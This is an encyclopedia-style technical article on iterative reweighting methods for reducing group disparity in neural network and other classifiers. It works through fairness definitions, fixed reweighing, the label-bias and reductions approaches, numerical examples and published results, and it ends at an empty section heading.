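# Iterative reweighting for group fairness in neural network classifiers

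## Group disparity, example weights and the reason for changing them repeatedly

Iterative reweighting is a family of training procedures that reduce group disparity in a classifier. Group disparity is the difference between demographic groups in one of the classifier's rates, such as the share of people it approves or the share of true cases it finds. A lender's model may approve half of the men who apply and a third of the women. A hospital's model may find most cases of a disease in one ethnic group and miss many in another. An iterative procedure measures the disparity in the current model, changes the weight given to each training example, trains further and measures again. It grew out of a simpler method that sets the weights once, from a table of counts, and is justified mostly by that method's shortcomings.

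### Classifiers and weighted loss

A classifier takes a person's features $x$ (income, age, past payments) and returns a prediction $\hat Y$, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. In a neural network, layers of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$, turn $x$ into a score $f_\theta(x)$ between 0 and 1, and a threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a prediction. Training requires examples with known labels $y$ and a loss $\ell$, which measures how wrong a score is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is $-\log f_\theta(x)$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-f_\theta(x))$ when it is 0, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Gradient descent moves the parameters in small steps that lower the average loss.

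A weighted loss multiplies each example's loss by a number of its own, the example weight $w_i$:

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary training. An example with weight 2 contributes as much to the gradient as two identical copies with weight 1. Changing how often examples are drawn has the same effect on average. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) points out that if training draws example $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected gradient is that of a loss with weights $p_i$. Code may therefore implement reweighting by changing the data sampler, without any explicit weights.

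### Three definitions, and a conflict between them

Write $G$ for the group and $Y$ for the true label. Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=b)$$

Equal opportunity compares only the people whose true label is positive, and asks for the same true positive rate in every group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=b)$$

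Equalized odds adds the same demand for the false positive rate, the share of true negatives that the classifier marks as positive:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the last two definitions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and raised two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy parity by approving well-qualified applicants in one group and carelessly chosen applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor of repayment if the groups repay at different rates. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always allow a perfect predictor, but this is an advantage only to the extent that the labels are trustworthy. Labels taken from past hiring decisions, for example, may contain the discrimination that the procedure is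 supposed to remove.

The word "positive" means label 1, which is the good outcome in a model of loan repayment and the bad outcome in a model of loan default. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this a frequent source of confusion. Someone who judges a finished procedure should check what label 1 stands for before reading any numbers.

Classifiers rarely satisfy the chosen equation exactly in practice, so practitioners accept a difference between its two sides that is below a tolerance, such as 0.02.

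Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict whenever the groups differ in their share of positive labels. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, with true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ in both groups, and let $p_a$ be the share of positive labels in group $a$. The classifier's positive rate in that group is $t\,p_a+f(1-p_a)$, so the two groups' positive rates differ by

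$$(t-f)(p_a-p_b)$$

When two groups have the same true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, their rates of positive predictions are equal only if their shares of positive labels are equal or $t=f$. A classifier with $t=f$ is useless because it predicts positive equally often for examples with positive and negative labels. With shares of 0.50 and 0.25, $t=0.8$ and $f=0.1$, the groups' rates of positive predictions are 0.45 and 0.275. Barocas and colleagues prove the general version for scores.

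Equal opportunity alone is compatible with equal positive rates, because it allows false positive rates to differ. In the same example, both groups can have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a positive rate of 0.45, but only if the classifier approves one in three actual negatives in the second group and one in ten in the first. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on how a false positive affects the person who receives it. The disparity measure has to be chosen before the first round of reweighting, since a procedure works on the disparity it measures and may leave others unchanged or make them worse.

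### Fixed reweighing

Deleting the group column from the data often fails to remove the disparity, because other features carry the same information. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained decision trees on US census records to predict high income. The gap in positive predictions between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with the sex column and 16.65 without it.

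Their alternative, which they called reweighing, keeps the data and attaches a weight to each example according to its group $g$ and label $y$:

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}$$

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence get weights above 1, and more common ones get weights below 1.

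Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people. Group A has 600 members, 300 of whom have positive labels, and group B has 400 members, 100 of whom have positive labels. The rate of positive labels is 0.50 in A, 0.25 in B and 0.40 overall.

| Combination | People | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 300 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 240 |
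| A, negative | 300 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 360 |
| B, positive | 100 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 160 |
| B, negative | 300 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 240 |

In the weighted data, the positive rate is 240/600 = 0.40 in group A and 160/400 = 0.40 in group B. The group sizes and the total of 400 positives are unchanged. The same holds for any table of counts, because the weighted count for group $g$ with label $y$ is $n\,P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)$. The positive share in every group therefore equals the overall share, $P(Y=1)$.

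These weights are meant to produce demographic parity in the labels. People also use them to reduce differences in error rates, but Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reweighting is not Harmless* that doing so implicitly imposes demographic parity, which can lead to more missed cases in one group.

### Balanced data, unbalanced predictions

The formula uses no information about the model. Kamiran and Calders argued only that a classifier trained on balanced data is likely to discriminate less, and they used experiments to test whether it does. On the census data, reweighing did reasonably well, but not as well as a more intrusive method of theirs that changes some of the labels.

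Reweighting can leave a classifier's decisions unchanged. A classifier that reproduces every label in the 1,000-person example has a weighted loss of zero, the lowest possible value, under the weights in the table or any others. It still approves 50% of group A and 25% of group B. Weights influence a model only where it has to trade an error on one example against an error on another. The extent of these trade-offs depends on the model, the features and the length of training, none of which appear in a table of counts.

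Roh and colleagues tested fixed reweighing as a baseline for their own method, which adjusts the weights during training. They used logistic regression, which is in effect a neural network with no hidden layers. They trained it on a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples, COMPAS (5,278 records of US defendants, with reoffending as the label) and AdultCensus (43,131 census records, with high income as the label). They used gender as the group in the two real datasets and averaged test results over ten random seeds.

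| Dataset | Equal-opportunity disparity, no weights | Same, fixed reweighing | Demographic-parity disparity, no weights | Same, fixed reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | .115 | .020 | .257 | .164 |
| COMPAS | .239 | .137 | .192 | .103 |
| AdultCensus | .054 | .134 | .125 | .052 |

Disparity in this table means the largest deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate. With two groups, this equals the gap between their rates multiplied by the larger group's share of the people over whom the rate is computed, so it is between half the gap and the full gap. When the disparity rises or falls, the gap does too, though not by exactly the same amount.

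The weights are meant to improve demographic parity, and they did so on all three datasets, though it remained far from exact. On COMPAS, more than half of the original disparity remained, and accuracy did not fall (.685 with the weights, .681 without). Results for equal opportunity were mixed. The disparity fell from .239 to .137 on COMPAS but more than doubled on AdultCensus, from .054 to .134. The standard deviations over seeds were about .005, so the choice of random seed does not explain the increase.

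Overshoot is a plausible explanation. The label counts in AdultCensus are very unequal between men and women, so the formula produces a strong correction, but plain logistic regression started with only a small difference in true positive rates. A correction based on the labels could have reversed that difference and made it larger. The published figures are absolute values, so they cannot confirm the change of sign. Whatever the cause, anyone who applied the weights without measuring the result would have deployed a model with a larger equal-opportunity disparity than the original.

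### Constraints on weights and fairness of classifiers

The fixed formula may be too crude, and a better constraint on the weights might carry over to the predictions. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) tested something close to this in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*. Boosting builds a classifier by adding weak models one at a time, and before each addition it raises the weights of the examples that the current collection gets wrong. In every round, their method, FairProj, replaces these weights with the nearest set that satisfies a fairness constraint. In the equal-opportunity version, the total weight on positive examples must be the same for both groups, up to a slack $\epsilon$.

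They describe the result as "constraints on training distributions, not direct guarantees on classifier fairness". Each weak model minimizes weighted error and does nothing to equalize the groups. The method then combines the weak models using coefficients computed under the original, unconstrained weights. The final prediction depends on the whole sequence of added models, in a way that conditions on the weights do not control.

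The experiments used decision stumps (trees with a single split) as weak models and ten random splits of each dataset. The groups were men and women in Adult and German Credit, and African-American and Caucasian defendants in COMPAS. Each cell gives the gap in true positive rates, with accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, no constraint | .185 (.854) | .097 (.745) | .188 (.669) |
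| Fixed reweighing | .115 (.853) | .057 (.749) | .179 (.662) |
| FairProj, $\epsilon=0.25$ | .043 (.811) | .046 (.733) | .188 (.669) |
| FairProj, $\epsilon=0.10$ | .029 (.804) | .063 (.735) | .169 (.660) |
| Exponentiated gradient | .000 (.761) | .000 (.700) | .050 (.586) |

The COMPAS results are the clearest example. At $\epsilon=0.25$ the ordinary boosting weights already met the constraint in all 100 rounds, so FairProj ran as plain boosting, and the classifier still had a gap of .188. On German Credit the gap was slightly larger with the tighter constraint than with the looser one, though the difference is well within the spread over splits.

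Part of FairProj's smaller gap on Adult may come from its much smaller model, which captured less structure of any kind. Plain boosting ran for 100 rounds, but FairProj stopped after about 10 at the looser setting and about 5 at the tighter one, because the weak models it was finding were no longer useful under the original weights.

Exponentiated gradient, the last row, iteratively sets its weights from the measured disparity of the classifier's predictions. It has the smallest gap on every dataset, but the zeros look suspicious. Its accuracy of .761 on Adult, with no variation over ten splits, is about what a model would score by predicting low income for everybody, and .700 is the share of good risks in German Credit. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies all three fairness definitions but is useless. Even a procedure that acts on the predictions can therefore reach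 its target this way, which is one reason to look at accuracy and each group's rates alongside the gap.

Adult and AdultCensus are versions of the same census data, and both studies used sex as the group. Fixed reweighing lowered the equal-opportunity disparity of boosted stumps from .185 to .115 in one study but raised that of logistic regression from .054 to .134 in the other. The studies prepared the data somewhat differently (48,842 records against 43,131), so the comparison is not controlled. Still, a formula that ignores the model seems unlikely to be right for both.

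### Letting the model's behaviour set the weights

If the weights depend on the model, one has to find them by training models. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) kept one weight per combination of group and label, as in fixed reweighing, but used a genetic algorithm to search for good values between 0 and 2. The algorithm trained a model with each candidate set of weights, measured its accuracy and disparity, and recombined the better candidates, over 50 generations of 20 candidates each. They compared the evolved weights with fixed and equal weights on 11 datasets, using random forests.

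Averaged over the datasets, fixed weights did not differ significantly from equal weights in the trade-off between fairness and predictive performance. The searched weights beat both on 10 of the 11 datasets when the measures were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only 2 when the fairness measure was a difference in false negative rates. The comparison slightly favors the search, because a method scores higher if it offers many different trade-offs, and 1,000 candidate weightings offer more variety than 1,000 random seeds of a single weighting. Even so, the searched and fixed weights had the same form, and the search added information about how the trained model behaved.

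Theory also gives a reason to expect that suitable weights exist. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes that the observed labels are a distorted version of unbiased ones, and that the distortion has a particular exponential form with one unknown coefficient per fairness constraint. Under that assumption, training on the observed labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the unbiased labels, apart from a shift in how often each kind of person appears. The coefficients cannot be calculated from counts of examples, so the method trains a model, measures the remaining fairness violation, adjusts the coefficients and trains again.

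This kind of adjustment needs far fewer models than a blind search, because the sign of the measured disparity shows which way to move the weight. In the example of 1,000 people, if the first model finds 240 of A's 300 positives and 60 of B's 100, the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.60, so the procedure raises the weight on B's positives and trains again. If the rates are now 0.79 and 0.68, it raises the weight further. If they are 0.76 and 0.82, the weight is too high and the procedure lowers it. Fixed reweighing has no such second step, though one might have caught the problem on AdultCensus.

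The iterative procedures differ a great deal in their details, but they share this loop:

1. Measure. Run the current model on labelled data and compute the chosen rate for each group.
2. Reweight. Raise the weights of the examples that would narrow the difference if the model did better on them, and lower the others. A step size sets how far the weights move.
3. Train with the new weights. A retraining scheme trains a complete model each time, while a single-run scheme changes the weights as one model trains.
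4. Repeat until the disparity is within the tolerance or the budget runs out. Each pass through the first three steps is a round.
5. Select. Every round can leave behind a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and the last one need not be the best. Someone has to decide which checkpoint, or which combination of them, to use.

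## Retraining the network after each change of weights

A retraining scheme measures disparity on a fully trained model each time, so the main remaining design choice is the rule that converts disparity into weights. Two rules, published in 2018 and 2019, keep a multiplier $\lambda$ for each fairness constraint and adjust it according to the size of the violation. They convert the multiplier into weights differently, and as a result one of them can train the network on labels that differ from the recorded ones.

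### Labels as a distorted copy of unbiased ones

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum assume that every person has an unobserved, unbiased probability $y_{\text{true}}(x)$ of a positive label, and that these probabilities satisfy the chosen fairness definition. The labels in the data come from a second function, $y_{\text{bias}}(x)$, which violates the definition.

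To express the violation as a number, they give each fairness definition a constraint function $c(x,y)$. For demographic parity and a group that makes up a share $Z$ of the population, $c(x,0)=0$ and

$$c(x,1)=\frac{g(x)}{Z}-1$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The average of $c$ over a classifier's predictions is the group's positive rate minus the overall positive rate, which is zero under parity.

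The central assumption is that $y_{\text{bias}}$ is as close to $y_{\text{true}}$ as a function with that much bias can be:

$$y_{\text{bias}}=\arg\min_{\hat y}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y(x)\,\|\,y_{\text{true}}(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle \hat y(x),c_k(x)\rangle\big]=\epsilon_k$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The angle brackets stand for the average of $c_k$ under the label probabilities $\hat y(x)$, and each constraint $k$ has its own amount of bias $\epsilon_k$. Jiang and Nachum imagine an assessor who tries to be accurate but is prejudiced, perhaps unconsciously.

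This is a standard minimization problem. With one multiplier $\lambda_k$ per constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives $\log y_{\text{bias}}=\log y_{\text{true}}-\sum_k\lambda_k c_k$ plus a constant, or

$$y_{\text{bias}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ y_{\text{true}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k c_k(x,y)\Big)$$

The formula is easier to read in odds, the probability of a positive label divided by the probability of a negative one. Under demographic parity, the exponential factor depends only on a person's group, so the assumed bias multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same number. This changes the probabilities of borderline cases much more than those of clear ones. If the number is 1/2, an applicant with an unbiased probability of 0.50 gets a positive label with probability 0.33, while 0.90 drops to 0.82 and 0.99 to 0.98.

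### Why weights can undo the distortion

Reversing the sign in the exponent turns $y_{\text{bias}}$ back into $y_{\text{true}}$. The data contain only labels drawn from $y_{\text{bias}}$, never its probabilities, so Jiang and Nachum put the factor into the example weight:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_k\lambda_k c_k(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\sum_k\lambda_k c_k(x,y')\big)}$$

Their first theorem follows from multiplying this weight by $y_{\text{bias}}(y\mid x)$, which gives $\phi(x)\,y_{\text{true}}(y\mid x)$, where $\phi(x)$ does not depend on the label. For any loss function, training on the biased labels with these weights is therefore equivalent to training on the unbiased labels with each $x$ weighted by $\phi(x)$.

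Suppose the assessor has halved the odds of a positive label for 300 applicants whose unbiased probability is 0.50. About 100 of them then have positive labels and 200 have negative labels. The weights are 2/3 for a positive label and 1/3 for a negative one, so each label has a total weight of 66.7 and the model learns a probability of 0.50 for these applicants. Their combined weight is 133, an average of 0.44 each, compared with 0.50 each for people in a group without any distortion, and $\phi(x)$ describes this shift in emphasis.

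Jiang and Nachum also prove that the shift does no lasting harm if the model is flexible enough and the data are plentiful. This guarantee is weak in practice because their error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/(4+2D)}$ for $n$ examples with $D$ features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data. A second version of the bound replaces $D$ with the number of dimensions in which the data vary, which may be much smaller. Both versions assume the correct multipliers are known and do not guarantee that the iterative procedure finds them.

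### The procedure and three rounds of it

For demographic parity, the procedure for finding the unknown multipliers works as follows:

1. Set every multiplier to 0 and every weight to 1, and train a model.
2. For each group $k$, measure the violation $\Delta_k$, which is the group's positive rate minus the overall positive rate.
3. Update each multiplier, $\lambda_k\leftarrow\lambda_k-\eta\,\Delta_k$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
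4. For each person $i$, add up the multipliers of all the groups that the person belongs to and call the sum $s_i$. The new weight is $e^{s_i}/(1+e^{s_i})$ for a positive label and $1/(1+e^{s_i})$ for a negative one.
5. Train the model again with these weights and return to step 2.

A group with too few positive predictions has a negative $\Delta_k$, so its multiplier rises, its positive examples gain weight and its negative examples lose weight. The weights stay between 0 and 1 for any multiplier values. After the first update they average about one half, which has the same effect as halving the learning rate under plain gradient descent. Rescaling the weights to an average of 1 keeps the rounds comparable.

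The dataset of 1,000 people, with positive shares of 0.50 in group A, 0.25 in group B and 0.40 overall, can illustrate the rounds. The example assumes that the model's positive rate in each group equals the group's weighted share of positive labels. The average score of a well-fitted network roughly matches that share, though the share of scores above a threshold can change abruptly. The first violations are $0.50-0.40=+0.10$ for A and $0.25-0.40=-0.15$ for B. With $\eta=1$, the multipliers become $-0.10$ for A and $0.15$ for B. Since $e^{0.15}=1.162$, each positive example in B gets a weight of $1.162/2.162=0.537$ and each negative example gets 0.463.

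| Round | $\lambda_A$ | $\lambda_B$ | A's weights (positive, negative) | B's weights (positive, negative) | Rate in A | Rate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | .500 | .250 | .250 |
| 1 | −.100 | .150 | .475, .525 | .537, .463 | .475 | .279 | .196 |
| 2 | −.178 | .268 | .456, .544 | .566, .434 | .456 | .303 | .152 |
| 3 | −.239 | .359 | .440, .560 | .589, .411 | .440 | .323 | .117 |

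The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates. Each round removes a little over a fifth of the remaining gap, so the violations shrink and the multipliers change less from one round to the next.

If the rounds continued, the gap would close at $\lambda_A=-0.44$ and $\lambda_B=0.66$, where both groups have a positive rate of 0.392. B's positives would then weigh 1.93 times as much as its negatives. Fixed reweighing gives a ratio of 2.0, computed from the table of counts without any training. For a model that follows the weighted rates exactly, the rounds therefore reach almost the same weights but require retraining each time. They make a difference when a model responds to weights in some other way. If a network moved only half as far as the weights suggest, the violation would persist, the multipliers would keep growing, and the weights would pass the values computed from the counts.

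The same updates work for equal opportunity if $\Delta_k$ is the difference in true positive rates. Equalized odds needs two multipliers per group. One is updated from the true positive rate and sets the weights of the group's positive examples. The other is updated from the false positive rate and sets the weights of the group's negative examples, which increase when the group has too many false positives.

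### Where the assumption may fail

The theory assumes that unbiased labels exist and satisfy the chosen fairness definition, which no dataset can confirm. If two groups differ in how often they have a disease, the true labels violate demographic parity, and weights that enforce it move the model away from those labels. The assumed labels also depend on the definition, so running the procedure on one dataset for demographic parity and then for equalized odds assumes two different sets of unbiased labels for the same people. The procedure can still reduce the disparity it measures in either case, but the claim that it recovers correct labels no longer justifies using it.

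Equal opportunity brings a further difficulty because its constraint function contains $y_{\text{true}}$, whose values are unknown. Jiang and Nachum replace these values with constants for each group and label, and they compute the true positive rates from the observed labels. The procedure therefore measures its progress against the same labels that are suspected of bias.

Bias may also affect people whose correct label is certain. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies an assessor who turns each positive label in the disadvantaged group into a negative one with a fixed probability, regardless of the person's features. Even a person in that group who certainly deserves a positive label can lose it with this probability. Jiang and Nachum's formula cannot produce this pattern, because a certain positive label has infinite odds, which stay infinite when multiplied by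 a finite number.

Reweighting can still work despite a mismatch of this kind. Blum and Stangl prove that a single weight on the disadvantaged group's positives, chosen to equalize the two groups' shares of positive labels, recovers the best classifier under this kind of mislabelling. The method also works if the data are instead missing some of the group's positive examples. Their proof requires that the groups truly have equal shares of positives and that the classifier's errors are equally common in both.

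When mislabelling and missing examples occur together, the weights can fail without any visible sign. Blum and Stangl's counterexample, scaled to 800 people in the disadvantaged group, has 200 true positives and 600 true negatives. Data collection loses two thirds of the negatives, which leaves 200, and the assessor mislabels half of the positives. The dataset now contains 100 positive labels among 400 people. This 25% share matches both the true share and the share in the other group, so the weighting rule makes no correction. But with half of the true positives labelled negative, the correct classifier makes as many errors on these labels as one that rejects the whole group. Requiring equal true positive rates recovers the correct classifier here, provided the disadvantaged group is small enough and the labels are not too noisy. Blum and Stangl worry more generally that the right correction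 in reweighting is "tied to the exact bias model".

A poorly chosen constraint can also make the classifier worse. If half of each group should receive a positive prediction, but data collection drops half of one group's positives, a perfect classifier approves only a third of that group's sampled members. A procedure that enforces demographic parity on this sample must approve people it should reject. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, likewise show analytically that parity constraints can lower both accuracy and fairness when label error rates differ between groups and the procedure does not account for the difference.

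### Results with logistic regression and with one neural network

Jiang and Nachum tested the procedure on five datasets, using logistic regression with a step size of 1 and 100 rounds in every run. They compared it with two other approaches. One trains an ordinary model and then gives each group its own decision threshold. The other adds a smoothed version of the constraint to the loss as a penalty. Each cell below gives the test error, followed by the remaining violation.

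| Dataset and constraint | No constraint | Group thresholds | Penalty | Iterative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 14.15%, .1173 | 16.60%, .0129 | 20.47%, .0198 | 16.51%, .0037 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 14.15%, .1195 | 14.43%, .0170 | 19.67%, .0374 | 14.46%, .0092 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 31.49%, .2045 | 32.53%, .0201 | 40.16%, .0495 | 35.44%, .0155 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 31.49%, .2373 | 31.63%, .0256 | 36.92%, .1141 | 33.63%, .0774 |
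| Communities, demographic parity | 11.62%, .4211 | 32.06%, .0653 | 28.46%, .0519 | 30.06%, .0107 |

On Adult, reweighting removed 97% of the demographic-parity violation and raised the error by 2.4 percentage points. Reweighting for equal opportunity raised it by only 0.3 points. Over all five datasets and four constraints, reweighting left the smallest violation in 15 of 20 cases, though the threshold method was compared in only ten of those. The threshold method was clearly better for equal opportunity on COMPAS, where its violation was a third as large and its error was lower.

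The Communities result is weaker than its small violation suggests. The task is to predict which communities have crime rates above the 70th percentile, so about 30% of the labels are positive and a model that predicts low crime everywhere has an error of about 30%. The reweighted model's error was 30.06%, so its violation is probably small because its predictions are nearly the same for every community, as with the suspicious zeros in Asiaee and Aryan's comparison.

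A lender may not be allowed to use group membership when deciding on an application. Jiang and Nachum repeated their demographic parity experiment without the group columns in the features. On Adult, the violation was .0334, nine times as large as with the columns, and the error was 17.37%. On COMPAS, the violation fell to .0256, but the error reached 42.64%. The weights still depend on the group during training, but a model without group membership as an input has to change its predictions for everyone with similar features, regardless of group.

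They also scaled the final multipliers on Adult by various factors and trained a model for each factor. A factor of 0, which means no weights, gave the lowest error, and a factor of 1 gave the lowest fairness violation. Factors between 0 and 1 gave compromises between the two, and with factors above 1 the violation returned.

The only neural network in these experiments had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Jiang and Nachum picked 20% of the training images at random and changed their labels to 2. The procedure then adjusted the training images' weights until the network predicted the digit 2 for 10% of images, the digit's true share.

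| Training | Accuracy on true test labels |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Corrupted labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Corrupted labels, adjusted predictions | 89.79% |
| Corrupted labels, penalty | 94.05% |
| Corrupted labels, iterative weights | 96.16% |

The weights recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy. The corruption breaks the theory's assumption, because a clear image of a 7 has almost no chance of being a 2 and yet was labeled a 2 one time in five. The method therefore still helped despite some mismatch with the theory. But the experiment had no demographic groups, and the procedure was given the correct rate for the digit 2 in advance. The result is evidence that reweighting can reduce the effect of bad labels on a network, but it provides little evidence about how much reweighting reduces group disparity in a network.

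### A game between the model and the multipliers

Agarwal and colleagues needed no theory of biased labels. They took the labels as they are and looked for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraints. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write each constraint as two inequalities, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low, and combine them with the error:

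$$L(h,\lambda)=\text{err}(h)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\gamma_k(h)-\hat c_k\big)$$

Here $\gamma_k(h)$ is the signed disparity of classifier $h$ and $\hat c_k$ is the tolerance. They treat $L$ as the stake in a game where one player chooses a classifier to make $L$ small and the other chooses multipliers $\lambda_k\ge 0$ to make it large. If a constraint is violated, the second player can increase $L$ by raising that constraint's multiplier, so the first player has to take the violation into account. The game is in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing its choice, and the classifier at equilibrium is the solution.

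The first player's move is a complete training run with the current multipliers. The second player uses a rule called exponentiated gradient. For each inequality it keeps a running total $\theta_k$ of past violations, which starts at 0, and divides a fixed budget $R$ among the multipliers:

$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k+\eta\,\big(\gamma_k(h)-\hat c_k\big),\qquad \lambda_k=R\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

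The 1 in the denominator lets part of the budget go unspent when no constraint is violated.

The 1,000-person example has four inequalities. Each multiplier starts at $0.2R$, and the two for each group cancel, so the first model is the ordinary one with a gap of 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.02 and an illustrative step size of 1, the total for "B's rate is too low" becomes $0.15-0.02=0.13$, and that for "B's rate is too high" becomes $-0.17$. Their multipliers move to $0.230R$ and $0.170R$, respectively. For group A, the multiplier for "too high" rises to $0.219R$ and the one for "too low" falls to $0.179R$.

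### From costs to weights, and to flipped labels

Training requires weights, and the multipliers give costs. For each person, Agarwal and colleagues compute the cost $C^0$ of predicting 0 and the cost $C^1$ of predicting 1. A wrong prediction costs 1, and predicting 1 also carries a charge or a discount that depends on the group. For demographic parity this adjustment is

$$\delta_a=\frac{\lambda_a}{p_a}-\sum_{a'}\lambda_{a'}$$

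where $p_a$ is the group's share of the data and $\lambda_a$ is its "too high" multiplier minus its "too low" one. Only the difference between the two costs matters for training. The example therefore gets the weight $|C^0-C^1|$ and whichever label is cheaper to predict.

After the first update in the example, $\delta_A=0.086R$ and $\delta_B=-0.129R$, so approving a member of B has become cheaper. The budget determines how much cheaper:

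| Combination | Weight when $R=3$ | Weight when $R=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| A, negative | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| B, positive | 1.39 | 2.29 |
| B, negative | 0.61 | 0.29, with a positive label |

With the larger budget, the discount of 1.29 exceeds the loss of 1 for an error. Wrongly approving a negative member of B now has a loss of $1-1.29=-0.29$, which is lower than the zero loss of a correct rejection, so the next training run treats all 300 of these people as positives. The next model would approve almost everyone in B, and the following update would move the multipliers back. Only the average over the rounds converges, so the method returns a randomized classifier, a set of models from which one is drawn for each prediction.

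Jiang and Nachum's rule cannot flip a label because it puts the multiplier in an exponent. It weights a group's positives relative to its negatives by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$, which can be very small or very large but is always positive. Agarwal and colleagues add the multiplier to a cost, so the result can change sign and flip the label.

Jiang and Nachum raise a legal objection to the flip. They write that training with changed labels could count as training on falsified data and may be illegal, and they consider a method that leaves the recorded labels alone to be closer to legal standards. They support this with a single law-review article by Barocas and Selbst and cite no statute or ruling. A defender of the flip could reply that it only changes how the calculation is written, since a positive label with weight 0.29 contributes the same to the choice of classifier as a negative label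 with weight −0.29, and the stored data do not change. Both methods also set weights according to each person's group, and a rule against treating people differently by group might apply to that as much as to labels. Anyone who expects to defend a model before a regulator should at least log the sign of $C^0-C^1$ in every round, to know whether flips occurred and how many people they affected.

A budget small enough to rule out flips would make the fairness guarantee meaningless. In the example, flips are impossible only if $R$ is below 2/3. Agarwal and colleagues guarantee the constraints only up to an error of at least $1/R$, which would then be more than 1.5, and two rates can never differ by more than 1.

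Their experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, 20,649 law students and 60,420 Dutch census records. The label was passing the bar exam for the law students and having a prestigious occupation for the census records. They set tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 and measured error and disparity on a held-out quarter of the data. The method matched or beat fixed reweighing, relabelling and group thresholds, within statistical uncertainty. Fixed reweighing gave good accuracy for the disparity it reached, but that disparity was often still large. Removing disparity reduced accuracy only slightly on every dataset except the Dutch census.

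None of these models was a neural network, and the theory does not fully apply to one. The proof requires every training run to find the classifier with the lowest weighted error of all those available. Gradient descent on a network instead minimizes cross-entropy, a substitute for the error, and may not reach even the lowest cross-entropy. A network can still serve as the first player, but the proven guarantee no longer applies.

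### Weights that depend on the single example

Both rules are crude because they give the same weight to everyone with the same group memberships and label, however close each person is to a change of prediction. Suppose two positive members of B have scores of 0.02 and 0.48, and the threshold is 0.5. A small increase in score would get the second person approved, while the first would need a much larger one.

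In *Adaptive Sensitive Reweighting to Mitigate Bias in Fairness-aware Classification*, Krasanakis, Spyromitros Xioufis and colleagues (2018) base each example's weight on the current model's error on that example. They train a model, convert its errors into new weights through a formula whose parameters differ between the protected group and everyone else, and repeat. A large error can mean that an example is hard and should get more weight, or that its label is wrong and should get less. The formula allows for both possibilities, and they search for the parameters that best serve accuracy and fairness. They found trade-offs similar to or better than those of earlier methods. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adaptive Sensitive Reweighting*, a short guide to the technique, warns that aggressive reweighting can overfit particular subgroups and that good settings may not carry over from one dataset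 to another.

Weights can also be based on an example's distance from the decision threshold. According to *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (2023), equal weights within a group tend to leave many examples near the decision boundary, where a slight difference between training and test data changes their predictions and brings the disparity back. The method therefore gives higher weights to the examples nearest the boundary in each subgroup, and it stops when the model's output is statistically independent of the group. The paper tests it on tabular, language and image data. Weights based on distance can differ sharply from weights based on error. A positive example with a score of 0.02 has a very large error but is far from the boundary, so a rule based on error may give it a high weight, while a rule based on distance gives it a low one.

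### Searching for weights without a multiplier

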